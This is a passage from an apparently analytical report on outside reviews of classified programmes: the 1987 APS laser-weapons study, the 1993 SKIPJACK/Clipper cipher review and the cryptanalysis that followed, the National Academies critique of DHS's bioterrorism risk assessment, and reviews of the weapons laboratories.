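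The security review also contributed to the report's most embarrassing error. According to Physics Today (1987), the group's draft gave the correct power for chemical lasers, but the SDI office had it changed. After the magazine Aviation Week printed the true figure, officials let the group write that the lasers had exceeded 1 megawatt. The group corrected the chapter but forgot the summary, where the first conclusion still said "exceeding 200 kilowatt". This was literally true, but the gap calculated from the lower figure was a factor of 100 instead of 20. The SDI office maintained that it had commented only on classification and that the Society was responsible for editing. The version published in a physics journal that July contained the correction.

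### The programme's scientists reply

On 19 May Frederick Seitz, a former president of the Society who chaired SDI's scientific advisory committee, told Republican members of Congress that the report was not worthy of serious consideration. He said it contained errors as large as a hundredfold, all of which made missile defence look harder than it was. Lowell Wood of Livermore and Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos supplied the calculations. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987) reprints all three men's statements.

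Their largest charge was that the group had overestimated the energy required of each excimer laser by a factor of 160. Canavan used the report's figure of 5 kilojoules per square centimetre of the missile's skin and a spot with a radius of 10 centimetres. This gave about 1.6 megajoules at the missile and about 6 at the laser, compared with the group's 100. He also divided the firing among ten lasers, whereas the group had assumed that one would engage every missile. The smaller spot accounts for a factor of about 16 and the extra lasers for a factor of ten.

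Patel first answered that the disputed formula was meant for X-rays. He and Bloembergen gave a better reply in *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987). They explained that ten centimetres was the smallest spot for which the formula was valid, and that no beam could stay that narrow after crossing the atmosphere and travelling between mirrors in space. They expected a spot of 30 centimetres to a metre. Even on Canavan's own figure, a pulse of 6 megajoules was still 600 times what a single module had achieved, so a large gap remained despite the dispute over the numbers.

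The critics had a stronger case on chemical lasers. Wood and Canavan argued that existing lasers were within a factor of three of the power needed against the missiles the Soviet Union then had. Bloembergen and Patel had based their requirement on future missiles with better protection, so the size of the gap depended heavily on whether the Soviet Union improved its missiles' protection. Bloembergen and Patel added that the best-performing laser could not be made much more powerful, so engineers would need a different design.

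The authors moved towards their critics on two other points. The summary had put the power needed by weapons such as particle beams at a billion watts. Wood and Canavan calculated 30 million for a neutral particle beam, and the authors then gave 200 million, with a range from 100 million to a billion. The summary had also given 100 to 700 kilowatts for the routine running of each satellite. The authors later gave about 100, roughly twice the SDI office's estimate. Seitz overstated his case, but these corrections lend some support to his complaint that the errors ran in one direction.

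The SDI office was more generous than Seitz. It praised the technical chapters as an objective appraisal and planned to measure its progress against them, but it called the conclusions "unduly pessimistic" and said nothing in the chapters justified the estimate of a decade or more. Holmes (1987) had made a similar complaint for the Heritage Foundation in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, the day after the report's release. Petras Avizonis, a member of the study group from the Air Force laboratory, told a newspaper that the group had not examined the timing in any great detail. The estimate was therefore among the least supported numbers in the report, though it was the most quotable. Wood and Canavan nevertheless conceded that timescales of a decade surprised nobody in the field.

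In *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics*, a defence of the study, Park noted that Wood and Canavan were the only people to have challenged it on technical grounds. They also complained about the process, saying that the group had not asked the SDI office to comment on the substance and that at least four of the six outside reviewers had doubts about SDI. Canavan later told *Physics Today* that the fault lay in the group's mathematics, not its politics.

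The Society made the charge of bias harder to answer by linking the study group, which was independent of the SDI programme, to its own political views. On 24 April its council issued a statement opposing any early commitment to deploying SDI, and printed it on the same page as a summary of the group's findings. Fourteen participants, including both chairmen, protested in *The APS Council and the DEW study* (Avizonis, Bloembergen and colleagues, 1987) that the council had associated them with matters that neither they nor it had studied. The Society's president conceded that it might have been better not to restate the findings.

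The study's effect on policy is uncertain. Congress was preparing to cut SDI's budget request by $2 billion or more that summer, but the SDI office had shifted its short-term plans from beams to interceptors while the group was still working.

### What the weapons achieved later

The group was right about deployment. *State of the Art and Evolution of High-Energy Laser Weapons*, a government paper written about 2009, says that the United States had made great advances in lasers but had deployed no high-energy laser weapon. Free-electron lasers remained especially far from the power a weapon would need. The group had estimated that a ground-based weapon would need a million kilowatts, but a free-electron laser at the Jefferson Laboratory in Virginia set a record in 2006 with an average power of about 14 kilowatts.

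Iodine lasers did much better. The Airborne Laser, a weapon of about a megawatt mounted in a Boeing 747, destroyed a short-range ballistic missile in flight in a 2010 test. Its power was about 200 times what the group had recorded, far less than the 100,000-fold increase the group's findings implied a weapon would need. But the target was easier than the one the group had in mind. Defense Secretary Robert Gates had already said that a useful weapon would need a laser 20 to 30 times more powerful, and the Pentagon later cancelled the project.

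Chemical lasers may also have been closer to the required power than even the corrected report suggested. *Half a Century of Laser Weapons* gives the output of MIRACL, a laser finished in 1980, as 2 megawatts, which would reduce the gap to about a factor of ten. But MIRACL could sustain this for only seconds at a time, and its engineers struggled to focus the beam through air onto a moving target, so power was an incomplete measure of how close it was to being a weapon.

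The lasers that did enter service were solid-state lasers, a type to which the 1987 report gave no section. The US Navy put a 30-kilowatt one on a ship in 2014 for use against drones and small boats. The lack of a beam defence against long-range missiles does not prove that every number in the report was right. The Cold War ended a few years after the study, and the 2009 paper lists cost, logistics and doubtful usefulness, as well as immature technology, among the reasons for abandoning laser projects.

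## The SKIPJACK review of 1993, checked when the cipher was declassified

In 1993 five outside experts examined SKIPJACK, a secret cipher, or procedure for scrambling messages, that the US government wanted the public to trust. Physicists could recalculate many of the figures in the beam weapons study, but nobody without a clearance could examine SKIPJACK until the government published it five years later. Academic cryptographers began attacking it the week it was published, and their results provided an unusually direct test of the panel's verdict.

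### A cipher with a way in for officials

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on an ordinary telephone using the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher whose design was public. Officials feared that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T agreed to use it, and the government agreed to buy a significant quantity of the new devices. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer then at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls the episode in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

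On 16 April 1993, the White House announced a scheme centered on the Clipper chip, which encrypted conversations with SKIPJACK. The two parties to a call shared a key, a secret string of ones and zeros, and anyone who had the key could decrypt the call. At the start of each call, the chip sent an encrypted copy of that key in a package called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Officials needed a second key, unique to the chip, to decrypt the copy. Two federal agencies would each hold half of this second key and release their halves for a lawful wiretap. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, presented this arrangement, known as key escrow, as a way to protect privacy while keeping wiretaps possible.

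NSA classified the SKIPJACK cipher, and the chips were built to resist reverse engineering. Buyers therefore could not tell whether the cipher had a weakness, either accidental or put there deliberately by NSA as a "trap door". NIST answered that a trap door would be unnecessary because officials could get the keys with a court order. This did not rule out an accidental weakness, or a trap door for use without a court order. The White House promised to let "respected experts from outside the government" study the cipher and publicly report their findings.

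### Two meetings and a month of part-time work

NIST invited 11 experts, according to the newspaper report *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993). They had to obtain a security clearance and agree to speak publicly about their findings without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined. The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia, the weapons laboratory; Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University; Stephen Kent of BBN Communications; David Maher of AT&T; and Walter Tuchman of Amperif, a computer company. Maher kept working on AT&T's Clipper telephone during the review, so he was judging a component of his employer's product.

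The five met from 21 to 23 June at an Institute for Defense Analyses supercomputing centre in Maryland, and again from 19 to 21 July. In between, each worked on separate tasks as time allowed. They dated their findings 28 July. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) gives a fairly full account of the process.

At the first meeting, SKIPJACK's designer explained the complete algorithm, the reason for each feature and the history of the design. The head of NSA's evaluation team then described how the agency had tried to break it. Other staff covered the access field, how keys were made and the chip's defences against tampering. The reviewers called the staff forthcoming, but their account lists briefings and discussions rather than documents, so readers cannot tell whether the five studied the agency's detailed results or heard a summary.

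The reviewers acknowledged that an evaluation on the scale of NSA's, or of the public work on DES, would have taken many years, so they concentrated on reviewing the agency's own process. NSA told them that SKIPJACK used building blocks dating back more than 40 years, and that it belonged to a family of ciphers developed around 1980 to protect classified information. The first version of SKIPJACK dated from 1987. Dozens of evaluators had tried to break it, many for at least a year, and the designers had revised it after each round of criticism. NSA had deliberately included some less experienced evaluators, so that habit would not limit the attacks they tried.

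A good process is evidence of a good cipher, but all of this evidence came from the agency that had designed SKIPJACK, so the reviewers' own tests deserve a closer look.

### What the reviewers tested themselves

Brickell specified a set of tests, and Denning ran them at NSA with help from the agency's programmers. She also took suggestions from Martin Hellman of Stanford, a leading academic cryptographer. Most of the tests checked whether SKIPJACK's output looked random, because any regular relation between the output and the key or the message might help an attacker.

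SKIPJACK turns each 64-bit block into another 64-bit block. In one test, described in *Appendix (in LaTex) to SKIPJACK Review, Interim Report* (1993), the reviewers encrypted 10,000 random blocks with one key and looked at eight chosen bits of each result. Eight bits can form 256 patterns, which should all appear about equally often, and the cipher failed the test if the counts were too uneven to be plausible. The reviewers repeated the test 10,000 times with different keys and different bits. SKIPJACK failed 0.87 per cent of the time, while a truly random function would fail about 1 per cent of the time.

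Another test used the output of one encryption to choose the key for the next. This process eventually returns to a key it has already used and then repeats the same loop. For a random function choosing among *N* keys, the expected length of the loop is √(π*N*/8). For about 4 billion keys, the formula gives 41,069 steps, and the reviewers measured an average of 40,343 over 2,000 trials. They ran only one trial on the largest set they tested, which is too few to show much. That set contained 2⁵⁶ keys, and the complete set of SKIPJACK keys is about 17 million times larger. The reviewers wrote that time did not allow them to go further.

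Passing such tests is a minimum requirement. An attacker who knows a cipher's structure can choose messages that exploit it, and that weakness may not appear when the messages are random. Denning therefore also studied whether the structure resisted differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for differences between the outputs that occur unusually often. She and her colleagues concluded that this attack would be no faster than trying every key.

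The reviewers also ruled out two narrower faults found in DES. A symmetry in the design of DES gives it a few "weak keys", and the reviewers saw no such symmetry in SKIPJACK. DES also has a mathematical property that halves the work of trying every key, and SKIPJACK did not share it. Kent, who already knew some of the ciphers NSA used for classified information, compared SKIPJACK with them and found its design sound.

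### The 36-year estimate

The panel's first conclusion was about exhaustive search, in which an attacker tries every key until one works. SKIPJACK's keys are 80 bits long, so there are 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 million billion billion, possible keys. One processor of a Cray supercomputer could try 89,000 keys a second, so it would need more than 400 billion years to try them all.

The reviewers also imagined a machine with 1.2 billion special-purpose chips, costing $1 each, that could try every key in a year. The one-year estimate implies that each chip performs one of SKIPJACK's 32 steps per clock tick, at a billion ticks per second. If each chip instead worked on 32 keys at once, each at a different step, it would finish a key every tick, and the machine would need only about 12 days.

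Brickell and colleagues forecast the cost of breaking SKIPJACK, which has 80-bit keys, by comparing it with DES, which has 56-bit keys. The 24 extra bits multiply the number of possible keys by 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. The reviewers assumed that the cost of computing halves every 18 months, so cancelling that factor would take 24 halvings, or 36 years. Breaking SKIPJACK would therefore cost as much in 2029 as breaking DES cost in 1993.

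This arithmetic is correct, but the panel also concluded that exhaustive search would pose no significant risk for 30 to 40 years. That follows only if DES was too expensive to break in 1993, and the reviewers' evidence for this was that nobody had demonstrated a break. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Multiplying that cost by 2²⁴ gives about $4 trillion for a machine that could find a SKIPJACK key in the same time in 1998. If costs had then halved every 18 months, as the panel assumed, the machine would cost roughly $10 million in 2026, which a government could easily afford. The panel was right that exhaustive search was hopeless in the 1990s, but its assurance for the following decades was too strong even on its own assumption about falling costs.

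### Objections to the panel

Critics began objecting before the reviewers had finished. In an unsigned message that circulated online in June 1993, under the heading *technical review of the Slipjack algorithm*, one critic asked whether any of the reviewers were cryptanalysts, people who specialise in breaking ciphers, and argued that people who build security systems do not necessarily know how to attack them. The reviewers in effect answered that NSA had provided the people who attacked the cipher and that they themselves had checked the agency's work. Hellman's suggestions helped a little, but he was not on the panel.

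The sponsor had also picked the candidates. Those who objected to clearances, or to judging a cipher they could not discuss, were likely to refuse to take part. Nobody has shown that this selection affected the findings, and the five reviewers disclosed how much they had relied on NSA. But a sceptic could not repeat the work, because the appendix's sample sizes and failure rates are useful only to someone who can run the cipher, and the review gives only the conclusion of its structural analysis.

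In 1994 USACM, the policy committee of a professional society for computer scientists, published a study of encryption policy by a panel that included two of the reviewers. The study described the review as limited in scope and noted that the reviewers did not have time to attempt a complete investigation but were satisfied by what they saw. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) also described the investigation as "limited by time and resources". Neither study claimed that the reviewers had made an error.

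The findings had little visible effect on opposition to Clipper, much of which did not concern the cipher's strength. In June 1993 a federal advisory board on computer security reported "serious concerns" about key escrow, according to CSSPAB's *NIST Crypto Resolutions* (1993). The board was still worried in September, after the review, and its resolution listed unresolved legal questions, the effect on the supply of affordable security products, and doubts about whether Clipper products could be sold abroad (CSSPAB 1993). Ten members voted for the resolution, and the member from NSA abstained.

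The government published the proposed standard for comment on 30 July (*CSSPAB Questions Clipper*, 1993), two days after the date on the panel's report. The short gap suggests that officials had already decided what to do and wanted the panel to reassure the public. Most of the comments were hostile, but the Commerce Department approved the standard on 4 February 1994.

### Blaze and the part outside the question

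Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a competing encryption system, had a different complaint. He told Gomes that the review would have limited value because the five reviewers would look at only part of Clipper, leaving many other places where someone could interfere with messages. The White House had promised access to the algorithm. The reviewers also looked at other parts of the system, including the access field, but they left some for a final report because those parts were still being designed.

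In April 1994 Blaze wrote a paper on a weakness in one of those parts. NSA staff had visited Bell Laboratories to answer questions about key escrow, then invited him to their headquarters and gave him sample encryption cards with a chip similar to Clipper. They agreed that he could publish whatever he found. Blaze did not know how SKIPJACK worked, but he did not need to, because he was studying what stopped people from using the cipher without sending officials a usable copy of the key.

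The 128-bit access field held a 32-bit serial number for the chip, the encrypted 80-bit key for the call, and a 16-bit checksum (a short code calculated partly from the other contents). The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a field with a valid checksum. It could not verify the serial number or the encrypted key, because it did not have the other chip's secrets.

A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. Blaze found that he could try false fields on the chip until it accepted one, which took about that many attempts on average. The sender could then transmit the false field with the message. The recipient's chip would decrypt as usual, but officials listening in could not use the field to find the key. Two criminals could therefore use NSA's cipher at full strength while avoiding the feature that justified its release.

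In its reply, reposted by Ferguson (1994) as *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, NIST pointed out that the technique did not expose anyone's messages to an eavesdropper, a point Blaze had already made. The agency added that a search of up to an hour was too slow for telephone calls, that NSA had already strengthened the production version of the card, and that criminals had simpler options, such as encrypting a message with another product first. It explained the short checksum as a compromise. Industry had accepted a checksum only if the whole field stayed within 128 bits, and the serial number and key took up 112 of those, which left 16 for the checksum.

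NIST also said that the chip's designers had fully understood such attacks from the start. If so, NSA knew of this weakness when it briefed the panel in June 1993, but the panel's published report contains no hint of it. The report was right that SKIPJACK was strong, but its readers could easily have assumed that the system would also do what the government promised. The panel's terms of reference had directed its public verdict to the cipher, which turned out to be sound. An uncleared researcher who had a working sample and was free to publish found a fault elsewhere in the system.

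The final report on the whole system seems never to have been published. The National Research Council cited only the interim report three years later. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end, but he considers the scheme unworkable anyway, because it required expensive hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free, and because a central store of keys would attract thieves.

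### Hours, then 31 rounds

On 24 June 1998, after abandoning Clipper, the government declassified SKIPJACK and NIST put its description online. The next day, a group of Israeli cryptographers that included Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, published its first results in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998). After "several hours of analysis", the group reported that it could break a version with 16 rounds faster than by exhaustive search.

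SKIPJACK mixes the message with the key in 32 repeated steps, called rounds. Cryptographers often attack a shortened version of a cipher first, then add rounds until the attack becomes slower than trying every key. The remaining rounds are the safety margin. The group had an attack on 16 of the 32 rounds after a few hours, which suggested to them that SKIPJACK did not have the large margin of a conservative design.

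The group next attacked versions of SKIPJACK that kept all 32 rounds but left out a few of its 320 exclusive-or operations, a simple way of combining bits. On 30 June, *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) showed how to break a version with four of them removed. By 2 July, *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) showed how to break a version with only three removed. This took about a million steps, or a few seconds on a personal computer. The result is only weak evidence about the real cipher, since the group chose which operations to remove, but it does show that SKIPJACK's strength depended on small details of the design.

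The best attack came from a new form of differential cryptanalysis, which uses differences that can never occur instead of ones that occur too often. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir presented a first version in 1999 and published the full paper, *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, in 2005.

SKIPJACK divides its 64-bit block into four 16-bit words. If two messages differ only in the second word as they enter round 5, their fourth words will be identical after round 16, whatever the key. If two messages differ only in the first word after round 28, working backwards shows that their fourth words must have been different after round 16. No pair of messages can therefore have the first difference and then the second. An attacker can use this to rule out keys. If working inwards from both ends of the cipher with a guessed key produces this impossible combination,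 the guess was wrong.

With 31 rounds, each suitable pair of messages eliminates about 4 billion keys. After enough pairs, only about one key in eight is left, and the attacker tries the remaining keys directly. The whole attack takes about a quarter of the work of exhaustive search, but it is entirely impractical. It still requires 2⁷⁸ encryptions and more than two billion gigabytes of memory, and the attacker must get the victim's device to encrypt at least 17 billion chosen messages.

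The attack fails on the full cipher because the extra round makes each pair much less informative. Each pair then eliminates only about 65,000 keys but still takes at least about 4 billion small calculations to analyse. Eliminating one key takes as much work as about 2,000 encryptions, whereas an attacker can test a key directly with one. In 2005 Biham and colleagues listed no attack on all 32 rounds except a general method that works on any cipher with keys this short. That method needs as much preparation as one exhaustive search, after which finding each new key is much faster.

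The panel's second conclusion, that there was no significant risk of a shortcut attack, therefore held up. But the panel had not told readers how close such an attack might come, and a margin of one round in 32 is thin, since methods of attack tend to improve. NSA may already have known of this technique and chosen the number of rounds accordingly, in which case the margin would reflect precise engineering rather than luck. The panel had already disclosed that there were 32 rounds, and it could have helped by also publishing how many of them the best known attack reached, much as the physicists published the gap between existing lasers and a weapon.

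Open review also produced errors. A second group, Lars Knudsen, Matt Robshaw and David Wagner, reported an attack on 28 rounds, but in 2001 Louis Granboulan found that it did not work. He could find the mistake because both the cipher and the claimed attack were public.

In their third conclusion, the reviewers found that SKIPJACK's strength did not depend on secrecy. Publication supported this, because outsiders with the complete design still could not break it. The reviewers also wrote that the design "must be classified", for two reasons. One was that anyone who knew it could build compatible devices without the access field, but Blaze had shown by 1994 that people could defeat the field without knowing the cipher. The other was to protect techniques that NSA used in ciphers for classified information, and by 1998 the government was willing to reveal those that SKIPJACK contained. Clipper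 had been abandoned by then, so the original classification may have been reasonable. But whether to keep the cipher secret was a policy judgement, and the five reviewers had much less evidence on it than on the cipher's strength.

Outsiders could check the panel's findings so quickly because a cipher's description is all anyone needs to build an exact copy and attack it. Their results still came too late for anyone deciding whether to buy a Clipper telephone in 1994.

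## National Academies committees on classified programmes

Some committees of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, review secret work. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security asked the Academies to check its classified estimate of the risk from bioterrorism. The committee reported its findings in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), published by the National Research Council, then the Academies' operating arm. The estimate was more like a dangerous-capability evaluation than a warhead or a cipher is, because it depended on judgements about what hostile people could and would do.

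### How the Academies run a study

A federal agency usually pays for an Academies study and negotiates the question with them, but the Academies choose the members and control the conclusions. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied to one of their committees. The ruling would have given government officials a say over the committee's agenda and meetings. Congress responded that year by adding Section 15 to the Act, which allows an agency to use the Academies' advice only if no federal official managed or controlled the committee and the Academies followed certain openness rules.

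The Academies must publish the names and short biographies of proposed members and give the public a chance to comment. They may not appoint anyone with a relevant conflict of interest unless they disclose the conflict and judge it unavoidable. That exception matters for secret programmes because few people understand warhead design without having worked for a weapons laboratory. The usual rule on balanced membership also applies.

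Committees gather evidence in public, but can close meetings to protect secrets, as other advisory committees can. They deliberate in private, and the Academies then publish a brief summary of each closed meeting. Outside experts review the draft report, and their comments stay confidential. The National Research Council named ten reviewers when it published the bioterrorism report, and noted that they had not endorsed its conclusions or seen its final draft.

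A study that draws on classified material must also pass the sponsor's classification review. If the Academies cannot publish the full report, Section 15 requires an abbreviated public version, and the rest can go into a classified annex.

### Ranking 28 biological agents

A 2004 presidential directive ordered regular assessments of biological threats to guide spending on defences. Battelle, a research contractor, completed the first for the department in 2006. It ranked 28 agents by the risk that terrorists would use them to kill people. Of these, 27 occurred in nature and one was an engineered, drug-resistant form of anthrax. The department classified the assessment Secret and later declassified portions so that the Academies could publish their review.

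Gregory Parnell, a systems engineer at West Point, chaired the 13-member committee. It included statisticians, public health specialists and experts in operations research, the mathematical study of decisions.

Battelle used an event tree that broke an attack into 17 steps. These included how often terrorists would try to attack, which target and agent they would choose, how they would produce the agent, and whether the authorities would stop them. Experts estimated the probability of each outcome at each step. Multiplying the probabilities along one path through the tree gave the probability of that scenario, and separate models estimated how many people it would kill. Battelle multiplied each scenario's probability by its estimated deaths, then added up the results for all of an agent's scenarios.

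As an invented example, suppose that terrorists planning an attack have a 1 in 10 chance of choosing a particular germ, a 1 in 5 chance of choosing an outdoor crowd, a 1 in 10 chance of producing enough of the germ, and a 1 in 2 chance of evading the police. The scenario then has a probability of 1 in 1,000. If it would kill 10,000 people, it adds 10 expected deaths to that germ's total.

The National Research Council reports that a typical scenario in the actual assessment had a probability of about 1 in 10 billion and would kill tens of thousands of people, so it added only a few millionths of a death to the expected toll. The largest tree for a single agent contained 192,928 scenarios. To reflect the experts' uncertainty, Battelle ran each tree 500 times with different probabilities, then charted each agent's average risk with a low and a high estimate.

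### Terrorists who can choose

The committee's main objection was that the model treated terrorists' choices like random events such as earthquakes, even though terrorists who learn that a city has stocked one vaccine can switch to another germ. In the invented example, if scientists discovered that the germ was ten times deadlier than they had thought, expected deaths would rise tenfold, but the modelled chance of terrorists choosing it would stay at 1 in 10. The committee argued that analysts should calculate the probability of a choice from the attacker's aims and options, rather than ask experts to supply it at the start.

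Parnell, Borio and three other committee members made the same case in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), using the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. They argued that the model would have multiplied small probabilities for al-Qaeda's choice of target and weapon, and so made the danger look insignificant. This argument is weaker, because any rare disaster has a small expected toll and the assessment compared agents with one another. The fixed probabilities were a more serious fault, since they could rank the agents wrongly.

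The Department of Homeland Security defended its method in *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008), arguing that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and the likely consequences of an attack when they estimated the probabilities. It said that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had defended this reasoning at a meeting in February 2007. The reasoning is reasonable for assessing the threat at one point in time. It works less well for a government deciding what to buy, because the estimates stay the same when a new defence changes the terrorists' options.

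### Dividing by an unstated total

The department reported each agent's risk as a share of the total for all the agents, rather than as expected deaths. This step, called normalisation, made the averages add up to 1. If there were only two agents, with expected deaths of 60 and 40, they would appear as 0.6 and 0.4.

The committee imagined a cheap germ detector, like a smoke alarm, that cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds. The two tolls would fall from 60 and 40 to 20 and about 13, but the chart would still show shares of 0.6 and 0.4, so an official could not use it to judge whether the detector was worth buying. The committee could not recover the original figures either, because the assessment did not give the total.

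The department replied that it had explained the method in both the assessment and a briefing, and quoted a passage that described the numbers as relative to total bioterrorism risk. The two claims are compatible, because the department could explain that it had divided by the total without revealing the total. The department also said that its main customer at the White House wanted relative rankings and had told the committee so. Relative rankings can help officials decide which vaccine to develop first, but not how much to spend on vaccines.

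### Errors in the calculations

The clearest mistake was in a formula for repeated attacks. Suppose after one successful attack, each further attack has a probability λ of getting past the authorities, and the series ends when one fails. The expected number of successful attacks is then 1/(1 − λ), or 10 if λ is 0.9. The assessment's formula gave 1.25, and Battelle's replacement gave 91.

The department admitted the mistake but called it typographical. It said the formula only adjusted how often attacks began, so the adjustment cancelled out when analysts normalised the results by dividing by total risk, a step the committee disliked. The adjustment would cancel exactly only if it changed every agent's risk in the same proportion, which outsiders could not check.

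The department had a better case on disease models. The committee objected to a model that divides a population into susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered people and calculates how they move between the groups. It thought the model needed more information than anyone had, so the precision of its results was illusory. The department replied that it had used such models only for the six contagious agents. It said the February 2007 briefing had covered plans for the 2008 assessment, and the committee had mistaken it for a description of the 2006 one.

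The department also showed that parts of the draft closely followed an email from Marc Lipsitch of Harvard, who had attended part of that briefing and wrote that he had only an hour's exposure to the work. The published report thanked Lipsitch for allowing the committee to paraphrase him. But Parnell and colleagues still complained that there was too little data for such a model of anthrax, although the department said the 2006 assessment had not used one for that disease. This suggests that the committee at least partly misunderstood the assessment.

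The two sides also disagreed about uncertainty. Experts had given a range for each probability, and the committee showed that using the average of each range would produce the same overall distribution of deaths. The department said it needed the ranges to show uncertainty to leaders, who might otherwise treat a ranking from 1 to 28 as firm. The committee was right about the mathematics, but the department had a sensible reason to use the ranges.

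### What the committee recommended

The National Research Council advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it, and not to extend the method to chemical or radioactive weapons. It thought the rankings were probably biased by an amount nobody could determine. It also thought ordinary peer review, or regular checks by an independent panel of senior experts, would almost certainly have exposed the problems earlier, and it recommended that such a panel oversee the corrections.

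The committee proposed several ways to model an opponent who chooses. In one, the government first picks a set of defences, the terrorists observe them and pick the most damaging attack, and the government then responds with whatever it has in stock. If *D* is the damage from an attack and *M* is the amount the response prevents, the government picks the defence *d* that gives

min over *d* of max over *a* of [*D*(*d*,*a*) − max over *m* of *M*(*d*,*a*,*m*)],

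where *a* is the attack and *m* is the response.

For example, suppose the government can buy one of two vaccines. With the first, even after the best response, an anthrax attack would kill 1,000 people and a plague attack 9,000. With the second, anthrax would kill 6,000 and plague 5,000. Terrorists would use plague against the first vaccine and anthrax against the second, so the government should buy the second, which would limit deaths to 6,000 instead of 9,000.

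The department objected that terrorists would not know these numbers. Even the US government, after a decade of modelling, could not always predict the effects of a biological attack. A realistic model would need to include what terrorists believed an attack would achieve, and that is even harder to find out. The committee admitted that it was assuming the worst, but considered this good management.

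The department also noted that Parnell had promoted one of the proposed alternatives at conferences for a year. He wrote the appendix describing it, and another member, Gerald Brown, co-wrote the appendix on the defence model. The draft claimed that Parnell's method "resolves all of the major deficiencies" in the assessment. Specialists often believe in the methods they work on, and the committee needed their expertise. But a conflict-of-interest check focused mainly on financial ties may miss this kind of attachment, which here gave the department an easy way to question the committee's judgement.

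### Briefings, documents and a changed verdict

In an interim report in early 2007, the committee had judged the method much more favourably, calling it "adequate but incomplete" and broadly consistent with accepted practice. The National Research Council stated then that the committee had based this judgement solely on briefings because it had not received the assessment in time. The committee later explained that it changed its mind after reading the assessment.

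The department disputed this explanation, saying that Parnell and Brown had time to read the assessment during a visit to Battelle on 3 October 2006, and that security records showed copies going to them and to the Academies on 16 October. It added that the committee had known about the fixed probabilities and the normalisation since the first briefings in August. The document therefore cannot fully account for the harsher verdict.

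Reading it did help, however. The department complained that Alan Washburn, a consultant who had attended none of the briefings or meetings, had been the first to raise the alleged mathematical errors, but one of those errors was real. A briefing may leave out the equation that contains the mistake, and the SKIPJACK reviewers had also relied heavily on briefings by the people whose work they were judging.

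In January 2008 the committee sent its draft to the department for a security review. Under the department's procedure, the technical staff responsible for the material read the draft first. They checked it for secrets but also wrote a 22-page rebuttal, which the department sent to the Academies with the results of the security review. The department also commissioned two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, to poll other experts, who considered event trees either reasonable or at least open to debate. The attachments to the rebuttal (Department of Homeland Security, 2008) include a letter dated 21 May to the president of the National Academy of Sciences, contesting one of the committee's key recommendations.

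The Academies published the report in September, about eight months after the department received the draft. The committee acknowledged that, after the security review, it had made a few changes to statements that readers might misinterpret. The draft, as the department quoted it, said that the assessment "does not consider intelligent adversaries", while the published version said that it "does not properly model" them. The published version also said only that Parnell's method had "the potential to resolve" the major deficiencies, a weaker claim than the draft's. The committee still advised against using the assessment. The changes made the report more accurate, but the sponsor had used the security review to argue about the science, and readers saw only the published version.

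The department also pointed out that the outside reviewers could not see the classified assessment, so they had to accept the committee's description of it. Reviewers without access to the evidence can check a committee's reasoning but may not notice that it has examined the wrong model.

### After the report

The Department of Homeland Security published the review on its website in October 2008, alongside its rebuttal and 287 pages of supporting material. The department promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, but it would decide which ones qualified. Outsiders could at least compare the two sides' arguments, although the full assessment remained secret.

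By then the department had moved on to its 2008 assessment. It said it had already corrected the formula and added economic and agricultural losses. Parnell and colleagues replied that none of the changes affected their judgement of the method. The committee had finished deliberating before the new assessment came out, so it reviewed only the 2006 version, and the department could present some of the criticism as out of date.

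The department never abandoned the assessment. About a decade later, GAO described officials using it to choose research projects, giving priority to agents whose estimated consequences depended heavily on uncertain data. This use is more modest than ranking threats for the whole government, and it makes sense even if the ranking is unreliable, because officials can still use the model to identify which missing facts matter. There have been too few biological attacks to test the rankings, so nobody can say whether the committee or the department was closer to the truth about the risks.

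### Reviewing the weapons laboratories

The Academies have also examined how the nuclear laboratories judge warheads without testing them. A 2009 study reviewed a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. If a component must deliver 10 units of performance and designers expect 14, the margin is 4. If their prediction could be wrong by 2, the margin is twice the uncertainty, which gives some confidence that the component will work, provided the designers haven't overlooked a source of error. The committee considered the method sound and valuable but found that the laboratories applied it differently. It also wanted them to document their methods better and work harder on the uncertainties.

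A 2015 study examined peer review inside the laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore both design nuclear explosives, so each has experts who can check the other's secret calculations in detail. The committee thought this system was generally healthy but was more concerned that the laboratories no longer held full design competitions, in which separate teams develop rival weapons. It recommended reviving these competitions through the prototype stage.

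Internal reviewers can catch errors that a visiting panel would probably miss, because they know the data and do similar work every day. But they are less likely to question a programme that supports both laboratories, or to challenge assumptions the two share. Sandia, which is responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts, has no equally expert sister laboratory to critique its work.

### Waiting for the test-ban report

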